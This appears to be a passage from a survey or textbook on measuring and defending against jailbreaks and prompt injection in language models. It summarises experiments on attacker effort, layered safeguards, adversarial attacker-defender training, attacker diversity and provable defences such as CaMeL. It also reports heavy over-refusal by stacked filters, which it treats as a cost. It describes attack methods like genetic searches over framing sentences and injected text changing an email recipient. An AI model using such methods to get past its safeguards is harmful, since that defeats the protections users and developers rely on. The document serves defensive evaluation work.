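A single ratio can summarise part of the curve. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, present a defence that trains a model to reason about where a conversation is heading before it replies. They measure the attacker's cost per success as

$$\hat c=\frac{\bar b}{\mathrm{ASR}},$$

where $\bar b$ is the average budget spent per request, including requests on which the attacker failed.

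In one experiment, an automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each request. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 3.5 attempts per request and succeeded on 90.8% of requests, so 100 requests took 350 attempts and produced about 91 successes, or 3.9 attempts per success. Against the same model with TRACE, it averaged 8.0 attempts per request and succeeded on 38.3%, or 20.9 attempts per success. With the defence, the attacker therefore needed about 5.4 times as many attempts per success.

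Across seven multi-turn attacks, TRACE increased the effort per success by a factor of 3.1 to 122. The highest figure is based on an attack that succeeded on only two of 120 requests. One fewer success would have doubled the multiplier to about 240, one more would have cut it to about 80, and with none it would be undefined. The unit of effort also varies between attacks (turns, attempts or search steps), so the multipliers are not comparisons of monetary cost.

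The average number of attempts per success depends on when the attacker gives up, so it means little without the cap on attempts. Suppose half of all requests succeed at the first attempt and the other half never do. An attacker who gives up on a request after ten attempts averages 5.5 attempts per request and 11 per success. Against the same target, an attacker who gives up after 100 attempts averages 101 per success, and one who gives up after a single attempt averages two.

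Five of the seven attack methods also supplied conversations for TRACE's training. The other two succeeded on 20.0% and 19.2% of requests, compared with an average of 14.5% across all seven. The attacks were run live, so these two results are better evidence of resistance to unfamiliar methods than a replay would be. But Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew which warning signs TRACE checks for could write prompts that avoid them.

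### Safeguards in layers

Most products combine several safeguards. If each of two filters lets through 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 1% will pass both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the correct formula. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of prompts that get past each filter, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two filters' failures on the same prompts. The share that gets past both is

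$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. A correlation of 0.5 between their failures raises that to 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, it is 10% and the second filter adds nothing. Failures can be correlated even when two safeguards work in unrelated ways, because a model answers some harmful requests much more readily than others.

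Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B:

- a filter for improbable text
- a check for unusual tokens
- two classifiers that read the model's internal activity
- a guard model that classifies requests and answers
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a procedure that answers several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote

The attacker was a genetic search, which recombines sentences that frame a harmful request and keeps the combinations that work best. The search had information about which safeguard was in place. Each condition had 300 attempts, from three runs over 100 requests. With no safeguard, 74% of attempts succeeded. The guard model cut this to 3%, but each of the other six safeguards left it between 65% and 75%.

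The experimenters then removed the guard model, which had hidden any effect of the other six layers, and attacked those six together. The first row of the table is the product of their published rates for the separate layers.

| Estimate for the six layers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate rates | 14% |
| Requests on which all six separate attacks succeeded | 47% |
| Attack on the assembled layers | 57% |
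| Attack on the strongest of the six alone | 65% |

Multiplication would have understated the risk by a factor of four. The second estimate accounts for some requests being harder than others, but it is still ten points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this shortfall to interactions between the layers.

Luck in the searches could also explain much of it. Repeated runs of the search with no safeguard succeeded on partly different requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, two such runs that each succeed on 74% of requests would both succeed on only about 67%. Requiring six separate searches to all succeed on a request would lower the figure further, even if the safeguards did nothing.

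The same result matters when choosing layers by how little their failures overlap. No pair of safeguards had failures that were clearly more correlated than those in two runs against the unprotected model. Differences in request difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between failures in pairs that did not include the guard model.

With the guard model included, the full stack let through 2.3% of attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a language model that reads the target's replies and rewrites the request, with about a thirtieth of the genetic search's budget. It succeeded in 19% of attempts against the guard model alone, compared with 22% against no safeguard. The guard model was the strongest layer against the genetic search, but it made little measurable difference against the language model. A test of a layered product therefore needs more than one kind of attacker, each aware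 of all the layers.

Testing each layer separately does not show how useful the full stack will be either. The unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless requests, while the seven-layer stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. Few developers could deploy a system that refuses this often, however low its attack success rate.

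### Training an attacker and a defender together

Live attackers can also help during training. In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender, and whatever one side gains the other loses. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a game makes the attacker's task too easy, because making the defender produce gibberish counts as a win. The paper's method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as separate models. It rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, but not when the defender produces gibberish.

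*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, which first trains the attacker alone, then alternates between updating the attacker and the defender. At each update, the model being trained generates several texts for the same request and becomes more likely to produce texts like those that scored above the group's average. The defender is also rewarded for answering harmless requests helpfully, which discourages it from refusing everything.

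Bullwinkel and colleagues compare the three methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using Paulus and colleagues' figures for the first two. The middle columns give attack success rates on four sets of benchmark prompts. The last column gives the share of requests answered on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
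|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

AdvGame gave the lowest attack rates, but its defender refused more harmless requests than AdvGRPO's. The larger attacker seems to have produced a stronger defender. But results vary between runs. In a related experiment with three random seeds, AdvGRPO's rate on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

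The benchmark prompts did not come from the attackers used in training, so the lower rates show some resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Because the prompts are fixed, the rates don't measure resistance to live attacks. Paulus and colleagues separately report that AdvGame's defender resists strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. They limit their method to attacks in natural language and leave strings of improbable text to other filters.

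Paulus and colleagues show that the game has a single equilibrium if each player can freely set the probability of every possible text, which real networks cannot do. The equilibrium also depends on the judge and on a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The proof does not limit the success of an attacker from outside the game, and it gives no guarantee comparable to the regret bounds for Hedge.

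### When the training attacker loses variety

A training attacker may settle on a few methods and leave the defender unprepared for others. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this in three training runs. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests, and a separate model converted each attack into a point in space, with similar texts close together. If $d_b$ is the average distance between the attacks for request $b$, the share of the original variety that remains is

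$$\mathrm{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}.$$

After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original variety. Attacks became more successful over the same period. Tava used interim results to decide when to stop, so the confidence intervals are approximate, but all three runs ended with nearly the same results.

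The narrowing also occurred against a defender that never changed, which counts against the explanation that the defender causes it by blocking one method after another. In a follow-up experiment, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one attacker against this fixed defender and another against a defender that learned. After 12 updates, the first attacker had kept 50% of its variety and the second 89%. After 24, the figures were 52% and 55%. The likely cause is the reward, which counts only success and gives no credit for variety. Each condition had a single run, and longer attacks explained part of the loss.

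By the end of the run with a learning defender, more than 80% of the attacks used the same four-word opening. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the others succeeded 52% of the time. The attacker had largely abandoned attacks that worked about half the time because slightly better ones were available.

This loss of variety could make a falling success rate misleading. Suppose an attacker uses method A in 90% of attempts and method B in 10%, and that A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%. The overall success rate is 59%. If the defender learns to block A completely but learns nothing about B, the rate falls to 5%, yet anyone who switches to B will still succeed half of the time. Neither of Tava's studies showed such a fall, since success rose in both.

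Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same narrowing and suggest that it may explain why their defender remained weak on the DAN prompts. Two techniques that keep word choice more random did not solve the problem. The researchers propose rewarding new strategies instead, as RETA's training does. Developers should still test the defender with attackers not used in its training.

### Guarantees for every input

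Tests cover only a sample of possible inputs, but a proof can cover all of them if someone can state exactly what must not happen. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes this approach to indirect prompt injection with a system called CaMeL. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. A second model reads untrusted material such as emails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only extract values for the program, such as a date or an address. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a security policy.

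Planted text therefore cannot add a step to the program, however the attacker words it, and an untrusted value cannot reach a tool if the policy forbids it. Both guarantees assume that the interpreter works correctly, and the second also depends on how good the policy is. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email. An attacker who can alter the email can change the address, and only a rule about permitted recipients will stop the agent from sending the report there. Planted text can also make a summary false without breaking any rule about tools. The design doesn't prevent jailbreaks either, because it trusts the user's request.

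These designs make agents less flexible. An agent that has to plan before it reads cannot easily handle a request such as "do whatever this to-do list says". Someone also has to write the policies, and strict ones will block legitimate actions or interrupt the user for approval.

Kumar and others proved a narrower result for filters in 2023, with a method called erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker adds up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request $P$. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, and so on until it has removed $d$ tokens. It blocks the prompt if a classifier flags any of these versions. One of them must be $P$ itself, so if the classifier flags $P$ on its own, no suffix of up to $d$ tokens can get $P$ past the filter.

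The proof requires a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text. It does not cover harmful requests that the classifier misses in plain form, or attacks, such as persuasion, that reword the request instead of adding text to it.

Extra checks also mean more false alarms. With $d=20$, the classifier runs 21 times. If each run had an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, the filter would block 19% of harmless prompts, though the real figure would usually be lower because the versions overlap. Protecting against tokens inserted anywhere takes far more computation. To allow for three insertions in a prompt of 100 tokens, the filter may need 166,751 checks.

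Some papers use "certificate" for a statistical limit, such as the upper limit on the failure rate after a test run with no failures. Such a limit does not rule out failure on any particular input.

### A combined protocol

A developer can combine these methods when releasing a new version:

1. Before testing, record the exact version and settings, the outcomes that count as harmful and the judge. Declare the attack budget in attempts, computation and working hours, and state what attackers may see.
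2. Replay the static suite several times on both the old and the new version. Run ordinary tasks on both as well.
3. Give new attackers the complete product and a description of every safeguard. Use at least two different search methods, and include attacks developed with the safeguards switched off, since these sometimes work better.
4. Record the success rate as the effort increases, and publish the curve up to the declared budget.
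5. Repeat each successful attack to confirm it. Add some to the next static suite and keep others out of training, so that they can test whether a fix works on more than the examples it was built from.
6. If the product relies on a proof, test its assumptions separately, for example by looking for harmful actions that the security policy permits.

In the running example, the 100 old attacks belong in step 2, and the developer needs the later steps whatever the replay shows.

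| Part of the protocol | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Static suite | An attack that used to fail now succeeds repeatedly | The new version has reopened a known weakness |
| Static suite | No attack succeeds | The new version stopped these inputs in these runs |
| New attacks | One attack succeeds repeatedly | The product is vulnerable to an attacker with this budget and access |
| New attacks | No attack succeeds | These attackers did not break the product within the declared budget |
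| Risk curve | Success rates at several budgets | These attackers do this well at each budget tested |
| Proof | The assumptions hold | No input covered by the proof can cause the specified failure |

When a search finds no successful attack, the developer can still estimate an upper limit on the success rate by counting each independent campaign as one trial, as Kaur does. Suppose 20 teams, chosen at random from a pool of qualified testers, each spend 40 hours on the product and none succeeds. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such teams that would succeed in 40 hours is 13.9%. The developer would need 59 teams, all unsuccessful, to bring the limit below 5%. If the same 20 teams each had 80 hours and still failed, the claim would cover a larger budget, but the limit would remain 13.9%.
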